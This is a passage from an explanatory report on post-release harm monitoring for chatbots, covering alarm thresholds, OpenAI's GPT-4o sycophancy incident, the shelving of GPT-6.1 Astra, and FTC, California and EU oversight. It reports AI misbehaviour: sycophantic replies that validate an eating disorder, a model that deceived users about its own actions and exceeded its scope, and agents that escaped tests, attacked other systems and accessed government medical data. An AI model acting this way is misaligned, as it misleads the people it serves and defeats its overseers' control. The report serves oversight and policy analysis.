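
Fear of blame may be the strongest reason people don't report harm. Companies fear that a report will be used against them in court, and families may fear the stigma of a label like "AI psychosis". The reporting form can avoid the label by asking only for symptoms and dates. As a model for companies, Bommasani and colleagues point to aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports on the regulator's behalf and some schemes offer limited immunity from enforcement. Full secrecy would be unfair to a bereaved family that wants to know what happened. It would be better to keep the report confidential but let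 courts demand the conversations behind it.

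## Decide what a warning sign means and act on it

Complaints, incident reports and odd groups of conversations reach the invented developer every day, and most of them will turn out to be coincidences or isolated mistakes. A signal is information strong enough to investigate. The developer needs to set that standard high enough that its staff don't spend their weeks investigating false alarms, but low enough that people don't go on getting hurt while it waits for more evidence.

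### Alarm limits and false alarms

Suppose the developer normally receives 20 reports of serious problems a week in one category. The number varies by chance even when nothing has changed. If the reports are independent of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of receiving exactly k of them in a week:

20ᵏ × e⁻²⁰ ÷ k!

For 34 or more reports, these probabilities add up to about 0.27%. Chance alone would produce such a week about once in seven years, so 34 looks like a sensible point to investigate.

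But the developer watches more than one category. With 50 categories that each expect 20 reports, it makes 50 × 52 = 2,600 comparisons a year and should expect about seven false alarms (0.27% of 2,600). It can reduce false alarms by raising the limit, but it will then take longer to notice a real problem. The table shows this trade-off for a problem that raises the expected number of reports in one category from 20 to 30.

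| Reports in a week that trigger an alarm | False alarms a year, 50 categories | Average wait before the real problem triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 57 | 1.9 weeks |
| 34 or more | 7 | 3.9 weeks |
| 37 or more | 1 | 8.4 weeks |

The choice matters less for big problems. If reports doubled to 40 a week, a limit of 34 would catch the change in the first week about 85% of the time.

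The invented developer could use the limit of 30 for categories that involve children or serious injury, and 37 for annoyances. Even if it used 30 everywhere and each first look took a day, 57 false alarms would take about a quarter of one employee's year, which is manageable for a company with 5 million weekly users. In practice there will be more false alarms, because reports aren't fully independent. For example, one news story can prompt dozens of people to write in. The developer should check its limits against how much report counts varied in past weeks.

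None of this applies to the most serious cases, such as instructions for suicide given to a 14-year-old. The transcript already shows what the chatbot wrote, and if a developer waited for enough cases to be statistically sure, more children would get the same reply. One credible report should start a review the same day, even though some reports will be hoaxes.

### Combining weak evidence over several weeks

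A weekly limit ignores everything that happened in earlier weeks. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has raised the expected number of reports from 20 to 30 a week. Over the next three weeks it receives 29, 27 and 31 reports. None of these reaches 34, but each is likelier if the expected number is now 30. For a week with k reports, the probability under the higher rate divided by the probability under the lower one is

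(30 ÷ 20)ᵏ × e⁻¹⁰.

This comes to 5.8 for 29 reports, 2.6 for 27 and 13 for 31. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by each of these in turn raises the probability of a real increase from 10% to 39%, then 62%, then 96%. By the third week the developer has good reason to act. However, the calculation compares only two explanations, so a television documentary that prompted more people to report would raise the probability in the same way.

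*CENTRY*, the proposal for continual risk estimation, extends this kind of reasoning to several hidden risks at once. Its model predicts the next exchange between the AI system and its surroundings, then measures its "surprise", the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to what happened. An exchange assigned a 1-in-2 chance scores 0.7, and one assigned a 1-in-1,000 chance scores 6.9. The model then revises its estimates of the risk from the AI system's training data, hardware and model. It treats these risks as changing slowly and conversations as changing fast, so that one evening of unusual conversations doesn't look like a lasting fault. If an estimate goes over its budget, the system intervenes, for example by restricting what the chatbot can use.

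One of the proofs shows that the chance of the true risk being over budget is at most the sum of two probabilities, both of which a developer would need to know before trusting such a system. The first is the probability that the estimated risk is over budget, and the second is the probability that the estimate is within budget while the true risk is over. If these are 3% and 2%, the chance is at most 5%. The developer can calculate the first from the model. To learn the second, it would have to find out which users were actually harmed, and almost nobody has that information for emotional harm.

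So far, *CENTRY* offers proofs and an illustrative example, but no results from a live chatbot. Many of the proofs depend on strong assumptions, and the paper calls exact agreement between its ratings and the true risks "a validation target, not a default property". The model's three sources of risk don't include the user, so covering a teenager's isolation would require a fourth, which the framework allows but doesn't develop.

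For now, the invented developer would do better with the simple calculation above. It could also try prediction-powered risk monitoring, a method cited in *CENTRY* that combines many automatic labels with a few reliable ones and guarantees a limit on false alarms. The developer's classifiers and experts already provide both kinds of label.

### From the first report to closure

Suppose complaints about lost sleep rise from 20 a month to 60 after an update. The first employee to notice opens a record with the date, the chatbot's version and the complaints in the users' own words. The date matters most, because the developer's two-day and fourteen-day deadlines start on that date.

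The owner of the risk then rates severity and reach separately. Multiplying the two ratings, as many companies do, can hide serious harms. On a scale of one to four, a death that affects one family (4 × 1) gets the same score as an annoyance that affects everybody (1 × 4). Severity should reflect the worst outcome that is reasonably likely. Lost sleep, for example, may mean a bad day at work for one adult but can help bring on mania in someone with bipolar disorder.

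Next, the owner looks for evidence that doesn't depend on complaints. Suppose the developer gave the update to a random half of its users first. Among under-18s, 6% of those with the update are still chatting after 1 a.m., compared with 4% of those without it. School holidays can't explain the difference, because both halves have the same holidays. With 250,000 teenagers in each half, that is about 5,000 more up late each week. Reviewers read 200 of the late conversations and find that the new version ends nearly every reply with an offer to continue.

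An interim measure needs less proof than a permanent one, provided the developer can easily undo it. Here the owner could add a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot not to make such offers late at night. She could also return everyone to the previous version. But if the update had improved replies to suicidal users, reversing it would help some teenagers get to bed earlier while giving others worse replies in a crisis, so the narrower measure would be better.

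The permanent fix might be to retrain the model to let conversations end. Before releasing the retrained model, the developer should test how it responds to people this change could hurt. For example, a chatbot that has learned to end conversations at midnight may do so with a girl who is awake because she is thinking of killing herself.

After release, the developer measures both the harm and the side effect. Late-night use is easy to count, but the side effect is harder to measure. If 750 suicidal teenagers use the chatbot each week and a fifth of them write late at night, clinicians could read all 600 of those conversations over four weeks. If 1% of the replies were poor before the change, they would expect six poor ones. They would notice a rise to 18, but they couldn't distinguish a rise to seven from chance, and the developer should state this limit in the record.

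The risk now goes into the register as an identified risk, with an owner and a limit. The test for it also goes into the set that every later version must pass.

The developer should also reply to the people who complained and tell affected users what went wrong, what has changed and where to get help. But a message to a teenager's parents about her late-night chats could expose things she meant to keep private, and a man whom the chatbot encouraged to believe he was a prophet may take an apology as proof of a conspiracy. A clinician should help write such messages.

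Somebody who didn't design the remedy should decide when to close the case. If the developer closes a case because it found no link, it should keep a record of its reasons, since later complaints may change how it interprets the earlier ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. In a short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

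During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and makes high-scoring replies more common. The April update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal, and people sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

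Before release, the new model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either, and its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the release process. The company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it decided to release the model.

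The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness for a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder and had asked for them. OpenAI admits that the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. By Sunday, the company could see the problem clearly from its monitoring and the feedback. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the faulty version was live for up to five days.

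Sycophancy was a known harm that OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged, and OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. An entry in a risk register, with a test and a limit, would probably have stopped this release. OpenAI did run a cautious trial on a few users, but it did not stop the release. A measure that a developer uses to train a model is a poor way to check the result, and the trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn.

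A sycophancy test helps only with sycophancy, so the more useful part of a plan is a rule for handling testers' doubts. In the invented company, a tester who thought a new version seemed slightly off could write to the owner of the most closely related risk, who could hold the release without proof of a problem. Reviewers would then read 500 conversations from the trial, which takes five people about two days. They would very likely have noticed the flattery, and they might notice a fault that has no name yet. Testers will often dislike harmless changes of style, so the owner and the chief risk officer should have to decide within three working days whether to release the version.

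OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user ratings looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In the earlier post, it had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Willison (2025), who had found the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage.

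### Choosing a remedy

OpenAI used two remedies that weekend because the faster one was only partly effective. The table compares the main options. The speeds for new instructions and reversal come from the GPT-4o episode, and the other speeds are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Speed | Whom it reaches | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions in the system prompt | Hours | Everyone, or one chosen group | Odd behaviour on other subjects; the model may drift from the instructions in long conversations |
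| Return to the previous version | About a day | Everyone | Old faults come back and improvements disappear |
| Filter on messages or replies | Days, if a classifier exists | Only conversations that the classifier catches | Interrupts harmless conversations and people who need help |
| Limits for minors | Days to weeks | Users whom the developer correctly identifies as under 18 | Restricts some adults; some teenagers move to other chatbots |
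| Retraining | Weeks to months | Everyone | New faults in places nobody tested |
| Withdrawal | Hours, if prepared | Everyone | Grief, and the loss of whatever help the chatbot gave |

Filters appeal to companies because they are quick to add and their effect is easy to show. Suppose the invented developer replaced every flagged reply about suicide with a crisis-line number. Even a highly accurate classifier could interrupt two harmless conversations for each real case. The filter might also leave people in real distress worse off. Someone who has just told the chatbot something she has told nobody else would see the conversation end with a phone number, and she might not mention it next time. The developer would then see fewer messages about suicide and might conclude that the filter was working.

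Limits for minors depend on estimating ages correctly. If the developer's age estimate wrongly classed 5% of adults as minors, 225,000 adults would lose features. If it classed 10% of the teenagers as adults, 50,000 teenagers would not be protected by the limits.

Retraining can deal with a problem more precisely, and OpenAI published an unusually full evaluation of one such fix in May 2026. It had trained ChatGPT to recognise gradually building danger and to use short safety notes from earlier conversations. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In single long conversations about harming others, the gain was only 16%. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a note wrongly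 saying that a user once threatened somebody could make later replies to him needlessly cautious.

OpenAI also looked for side effects in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. This is only somewhat reassuring, because user preference is the kind of measure that failed to reveal the GPT-4o fault. Everyday chats also include few of the people whom excess caution would mostly harm, such as novelists or widows who write about dark subjects for good reasons. The invented developer should build a separate test from conversations with such people and count how often the new version refuses or brushes them off.

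When a warning sign is serious and its cause is unclear, the developer should usually first roll back the model or change its instructions, then retrain it and test the result. Withdrawing a general assistant should be the last resort, but withdrawing a single feature may be the right first step if the developer can't make it safe.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promise to block releases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. This decision is the clearest evidence that OpenAI will now block a release because of a model's behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had done more than people asked without checking with them. According to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model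 over safety worries*, the deception included failing to tell people about actions the model had or hadn't taken.

The model's faults were closely tied to its strengths. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told journalists that the company had to keep the model within scope while "avoiding laziness" when a task became difficult. Developers of consumer chatbots face a similar problem when making a chatbot more careful also makes it give up on people.

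In 2025 OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other behaviours, as a reason to block a launch, and in this case it kept its word. It had also begun to apply a blocking test earlier in the process. For GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. Outside pressure probably helped. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that, twelve days before the decision, the company disclosed six incidents and started a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

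These cases concern AI agents that exceed their instructions. The record is weaker on the problems closest to the GPT-4o episode, such as chatbots that flatter lonely people. OpenAI started testing for emotional reliance and publishing the results, as it had promised. But it released both GPT-5.1 models despite their slightly worse scores on those tests, and replies that encourage reliance became much more common with GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.1 decision may have been reasonable, since one of the models had better live results. Still, it isn't clear how bad a result on emotional reliance would have to be for OpenAI to stop a release.

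OpenAI has stopped at least one consumer feature. In March 2026 it indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT because of mental-health risks and errors in its age checks, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). The company was also moving away from risky consumer products at the time, so it had a strategic reason to postpone the feature as well. A case in which stopping a feature goes against a company's business interests would be a better test of its plan.

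### Revenue and the power to stop

Stopping usually does have a commercial cost. In the sleep example, the 5,000 extra teenagers who chat after one in the morning raise engagement, and the remedy works by making them use the product less. A head of product whose bonus depends on hours of use would lose money by fixing the fault. The developer should therefore not tie the pay of people who own risks to usage or sales. The developer can fairly consider commercial reasons when choosing between two equally effective remedies, but not when deciding whether a limit has been crossed.

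Competition adds to the pressure. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users responded to the decision by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. A month earlier, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI pausing some work while Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were good enough to continue, as both companies prepared to go public. In April 2025, OpenAI had revised its framework for catastrophic risks so that it might consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

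That rule makes some sense for weapons, because withholding a second model prevents less harm if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. It doesn't work for emotional harm, because a second sycophantic chatbot hurts its own users whether or not the first one exists. The invented developer's plan should say that a rival's conduct is not a reason to loosen a limit.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for shelving the model but thinks it negligent to leave such decisions to any private company. He notes that OpenAI seems to have waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Governments are starting to gain some of the powers this would require. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, describes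 a US bill that would require AI companies to be able to switch off, slow down or pause their models at any time. It also reports that in August 2026 the European Union gained powers to inspect models, restrict their access to its market and fine their providers.

Government approval before release makes more sense for a powerful new model than for a chatbot that gets a new system prompt every few weeks. An official who had to approve each change would either delay urgent repairs or approve nearly everything without reading it. OpenAI changed its chatbot's instructions within hours on that Sunday night in 2025, and a regulator is unlikely to act that fast. Within the company, the risk's owner and the chief risk officer should therefore have the power to order a stop, and a regulator should be able to order one if they fail to.

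Restoring a version or feature that caused harm is rarely urgent, and the developer has the most to gain from it. So after a death or a serious injury to a child, the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide that its remedy has worked. It could commit in its plan to having an outside clinician and an independent tester examine the evidence first, and to publishing their opinion if it goes ahead against their advice.

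## What regulators can check

A regulator that examines the invented developer's plan can ask whether the plan exists, whether the developer followed it, and whether it reduced harm.

A developer can show that a plan exists just by handing over the document. But a developer without a plan could write one after the regulator's letter arrives, so the regulator should also ask for every earlier version and the automatic record of when staff saved each one.

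To check whether the developer followed the plan, a regulator needs the reviewers' notes, the weekly counts, and the dates on which staff noticed problems and made decisions. It could pick ten old complaints at random and ask for all the records of how each one was handled. A company would find it harder to invent two years of notes by different people than to tidy up its policies before an inspection.

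Regulators will find it hardest to establish whether the plan reduced harm, because they have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the plan. Useful records include the results of releasing an update to a random half of users, or of repeating the same survey over several months. Often nobody has collected these records, so regulators can't get them even if they have the power to demand them.

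### The FTC's questions to seven companies

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI) to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm, especially to children. The *Order to File a Special Report* contains 23 numbered requests, called specifications, and is probably the fullest list of questions on the subject that any regulator has published. It covers any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, such as by offering emotional support or educational advice. A general assistant like the invented chatbot would therefore fit.

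Five specifications bear most directly on a risk-monitoring plan.

| Specification | What the company must supply | What it helps a regulator check |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Its standards for release, how it chose which harms to monitor, its measures and thresholds, the safeguards it rejected and why, and the job title of whoever approved each version | Whether a plan existed before release |
| 13 | How it detects and evaluates harms after release, and the expertise of the people who do it | Whether monitoring exists and who does it |
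| 14 | The safeguards it considered or tested after release, the results, and which ones it adopted or removed | Whether it acted on what it found, and whether that worked |
| 17 | Monthly complaints by topic and age group, how many it escalated or resolved, and documents about staff concerns | Whether it followed its own procedures |
| 19 | All research on a possible link between the product and harm, or on what keeps people using it | Whether harm fell, and what the company knew |

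A company official had to swear to the answers, which were due 45 days after the company received the order. Most of the answers had to cover the period back to January 2022.

The request for staff concerns in specification 17 covers employees, agents and contractors. In her statement on the study, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak mentioned reports that companies might have ignored their own employees' warnings about young users (The Washington Times, 2025). OpenAI's answer should probably include any doubts its testers put in writing before the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

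Specification 19 is broader than it looks, because the FTC defines research to include A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. A company that has never studied whether its chatbot harms anyone must still disclose any test of whether a more flattering version kept people talking longer. It must also disclose outside studies it has read.

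### A test for overlooked harms

The FTC defines a "Negative Impact" as "any actual or potential adverse effect" that relates even partly to the chatbot's replies, use, design or software. Excessive use counts as one. The definition doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the effect or proved its cause, so it is much wider than California SB 1119's definition of a covered harm.

However, a company can only report the effects it has noticed. The FTC partly solved this problem with a second category, "Common Complaint Topics". These are the ten leading subjects of complaints about the chatbot, excluding technical glitches and anything the company already considers a negative impact. The company therefore has to report common complaints that it has not recognised as harms.

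This also makes it harder for a developer to avoid questions by denying that something is harmful. Suppose many users of the invented chatbot complain that its personality has changed and that they miss the old one. If the developer treats their grief as a harm, it has to explain how it monitors that grief. Otherwise, the subject goes on the list of ten, and the developer has to answer much the same questions.

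The list's weakness is that it ranks subjects by number of complaints, not by seriousness. Suppose the invented developer receives 24,000 complaints a year, and the tenth subject on its list accounts for 300. Forty complaints from people whose relationships ended after the chatbot wrote all their messages would not make the list. On a literal reading, they would still count as a negative impact, but the developer sorts the complaints and might file them under "other". The FTC also asked for complaints relating to users under 25, whatever the subject, so the complaints missed this way would mainly concern users 25 and older. A regulator could close the gap by asking for a random sample of complaints that fit no category.

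Another request, specification 15, could produce too much information. It requires companies to give details of each reply they have associated with a negative impact or a common complaint. If the invented developer counted all 28,990 weekly flags from the earlier classifier example, it would have about 1.5 million entries a year, most of them false alarms. A developer that never ran a classifier might have almost no entries.

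The FTC also asked for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of the time people spend with each chatbot. Even these figures could miss the heaviest users. The invented chatbot has 250,000 weekly users above the 95th percentile, so the few thousand who might talk to it for six hours a night would barely change that percentile.

### What has followed from the order

The FTC appears not to have published a report from the study by early December 2026. Such studies often take years from the first request to publication, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Any report may not help parents compare products, because the FTC has said it will publish confidential commercial information only in aggregated or anonymous form.

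The study has no specific law-enforcement purpose, and no enforcement appears to have followed from it. On 30 September 2026, however, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are orders to produce evidence ahead of a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify.

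The investigation followed incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other companies' systems, so it may reveal little about how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the 2025 study, and neither CBS News nor Curi links the investigation to that study.

The FTC can use consumer protection law to check whether a developer followed its plan. If a company publishes a promise about safety and breaks it, the FTC can argue that the company deceived its customers. This also gives companies a reason to publish vague promises. A developer risks very little by saying it "takes safety seriously," but if it promises to read 500 conversations a week and reads only 300, the FTC could show that it broke its promise.

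### California's child safety audits

SB 1119 requires an operator that lets children use its chatbot to have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's first release if that is later. The operator must repeat the audit every two years. It also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification that, according to its own risk assessment, makes the chatbot riskier for children. This requirement gives the operator another motive to play down its updates.

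The text that CalMatters reproduces contains two versions of the audit rules. The second applies if another law, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. AB 1405 became law on 9 September 2026, so the second version will almost certainly apply.

Under both versions, auditors get access to all the documentation they reasonably need. The operator may make them read it on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking to protect trade secrets or users' privacy. The auditor's report must describe:

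- the operator's policies and whether it adhered to them;
- the safeguards it adopted and the tests it ran to see whether they work;
- any material departures from the law, with an explanation;
- its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

AB 1405 also requires the auditor to describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the evidence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor who never saw a conversation would have to disclose that. But the full report goes to the operator, which then writes its own summary for the state's attorney general within 30 business days. The summary must cover the findings listed above but need not include the auditor's account of what was missing. A company officer must confirm that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The public gets only a "high-level summary", within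 90 days.

The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", a term that SB 1119 doesn't define, and must keep it confidential. If the only evidence of a problem is in the report, the attorney general could be unable to show cause for obtaining it. Complaints and news stories may provide cause, and the attorney general's complaints channel, due by 2028, should help. Giving the attorney general every report automatically would be simpler, since the confidentiality rule already protects trade secrets.

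The two laws are also poorly coordinated at the start. Auditors must register with the state from 1 January 2029, but the first audits are due that same day, so many will probably take place before registration is compulsory. AB 1405's detailed independence rules apply to registered auditors. For example, they bar an auditor from checking its own work or assigning someone who held a relevant job at the company within the past year. The version of SB 1119 that will apply requires an independent auditor but omits the other version's detailed rules. Developers could avoid doubts about independence by choosing auditors who meet the AB 1405 standard anyway.

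Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If a careless error switched off the time limits for 10,000 Californian children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. Families can sue over actual harm from failures in the crisis protocol, default settings and several other protections, but not over a poor risk assessment.

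The invented developer would probably be exempt until 2032, because it would have to earn $100 a year from each of its 5 million weekly users to reach the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The exemption also covers the duty to keep audit documentation while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward, so a small developer could delete records that an auditor would later need.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

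The Digital Services Act has stricter audit rules, in Articles 37 and 42. The table compares them with California's.

| | SB 1119 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every two years, and before some riskier changes | At least once a year |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with duties to children | Compliance with the Act's main duties, including the assessment of systemic risks |
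| What the auditor can see | Necessary documentation | Relevant data and premises, with answers to questions |
| What the regulator receives | The company's summary; the full report for cause | The full report |
| What the public receives | A high-level summary | The report, with some information removed |
| Who is exempt | Companies under $500 million in revenue, until 2032 | Services with fewer than 45 million monthly EU users |

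The European rules are better on nearly every point. Access to data matters most, because an auditor who sees only documents has to trust the company's description of its chatbot's conversations. Publication lets researchers and journalists look for problems the auditor missed.

Social networks, online shops and search engines published the first of these audits in late 2024. The audits included negative conclusions about particular duties, so at least some auditors will criticise the companies that pay them. But they are a poor guide to auditing chatbots, because the audited services mainly show people posts, products or links, while ChatGPT's auditor will have to judge how well OpenAI assesses the risks of private conversations. The duties start for ChatGPT at the end of December 2026, so its first audit is unlikely to be public before late 2027.

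### What a count of crisis referrals can show

SB 243's yearly reports are less ambitious. Each operator must tell the state how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not identify users.

The number of referrals can show whether a protocol is working at all. If a chatbot with millions of users reported none, something would be badly wrong. A sudden fall after an update would also be worth asking about.

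The count of referrals can't show whether the chatbot referred the right people. The invented chatbot has 7,500 suicidal users a week, or 390,000 cases a year if a person is counted again in each week that she shows the signs. If it made one referral in 90% of these cases and no others, it would report 351,000 referrals. A worse version could make one referral in only half of these cases, or 195,000, plus 156,000 referrals of people who were writing crime novels or discussing the news, and it would report the same total.

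Counts are also hard to compare across companies, because a higher count may mean that a chatbot has more users, more users in distress, or a more sensitive filter. The state also can't tell from a count whether anybody called the crisis line, or whether the chatbot gave the number and then ended the conversation. To judge the protocol, the state would also need the number of users, an estimate of how many suicidal people the chatbot failed to refer, and clinicians' ratings of a random sample of replies. The invented developer's plan already produces most of this information.

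### What lawsuits have brought to light

Lawsuits give access to some of the evidence that audits may miss, because courts can order companies to hand over internal messages and order executives to answer questions under oath. But so far, the cases against OpenAI have produced far more allegations than findings.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Its complaint also describes conversations between ChatGPT and minors (The Innovation Attorney, *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*). Florida claims negligence and deceptive practices, and wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without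 their parents' consent (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states want product changes, penalties and damages. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT has at times discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children, including parental controls and break reminders.

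No court has yet decided whether these claims are true. Fortune points out that all the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that the new version may be no safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of its protections didn't work as intended. A ruling on the old version could still leave parents unsure whether the current one is safe.

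Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading a gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office, but an investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing. The claim that OpenAI suppressed warnings will be easier to test if the case gets far enough for the two sides to exchange documents.

The families' cases may never produce a ruling. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that five wrongful-death cases against companion platforms have been settled. A settlement can spare a grieving family years in court, but it usually leaves open whether the chatbot caused the death, and it may keep the company's documents private. Settlements can still change products. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with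 nearly every state.

Litigation has also revealed some of the usage figures regulators need to turn complaint counts into rates. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general, in a court notice, cited a complaint from Kentucky that said Character.AI's own records showed more than 21.6 million US accounts.

That notice was part of the bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker, which has raised the question of who gets a chatbot's records when its developer fails. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the assets for sale included the chats of 2.1 million minors. The only disclosed bidder had been formed the day before it was selected. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the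 company had built its models and whether the company had a legal right to the data. SB 1119 will ban operators from selling children's personal information gathered through a chatbot, but only from July 2027.

The invented developer's plan should name an independent custodian to take over the safety records if the company fails. The custodian would keep the records that the law or a pending case requires and delete the rest. Deleting everything would protect privacy but destroy evidence that families and regulators may need.

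### Whether audits only reward paperwork

The most common criticism of audits is that a company can pass them by keeping good records. SB 1119 is open to this criticism because much of its audit concerns whether the operator has policies and follows them. Suppose the invented developer had set its limit for poor replies to suicidal users at 10% instead of 1%. An auditor might confirm that the developer measured the rate every week, stayed under the limit and documented everything, even though 750 people a week got a poor reply.

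Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, criticises the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026). He objects that both laws rely mainly on companies to test themselves, so a company chooses the method and even defines the harmful behaviour. He prefers the approach of European food law, in which the law defines what is safe and public authorities take samples to check.

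Paperwork is still useful in an audit. Without a written limit, nobody could tell that 10% was too high. Records made at the time are also hard to fake later, and an auditor can notice when some are missing. SB 1119 goes somewhat beyond policies by requiring the report to include documentation of tests of whether the safeguards work. But the tests are the operator's own, and the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat them.

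Food-style sampling would answer much of the criticism and needn't cost much. An auditor could draw 300 conversations that the invented developer's clinicians had already graded and have other clinicians grade them again without seeing the first grades. At ten minutes each, this would take 50 hours. If the developer's clinicians had judged three replies poor and the auditor's clinicians judged 15 poor, the developer's published rate of 1% would depend on a lenient standard. The choice of conversations couldn't explain the difference, because both groups would have read the same ones.

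It isn't clear whether SB 1119 gives auditors access to conversations, because it mentions "documentation" but not conversations. Legislators should clarify this before 2029. They should also consider having the state assign auditors, since a company that chooses its own can look for a lenient one. AB 1405 lets people report auditors' misconduct, but an auditor can be lenient without breaking any rule.

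Even with good sampling, nobody knows how much harm a given number of flattering replies causes, whereas a food inspector who finds salmonella knows roughly what it does to people. Audits can therefore establish whether a developer followed its plan and measured honestly, but the regulator may itself have to order or pay for studies of people to get evidence about harm.

### Records to request from the invented developer

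A regulator with limited time could start with these records:

1. the plan as it stood on the day of release, and every later version with its date;
2. the risk register, including entries that the developer removed and its reasons;
3. the reviewers' original notes for three randomly chosen weeks, with the number of conversations they read by age group and language;
4. the ten most common complaint subjects that are not in the register, and 200 random complaints that staff filed under "other";
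5. for every crossed limit, the dates on which somebody first noticed the problem, made a decision and acted on it;
6. the release decision for each of the last five versions, with any objections from staff or testers;
7. 300 graded conversations, without names, for outside clinicians to reread;
8. the results of every comparison between versions, including the ones that the developer stopped early or never published.

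If the developer doesn't have one of these records, the regulator should ask for a signed statement that explains why.

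## What outside researchers can check

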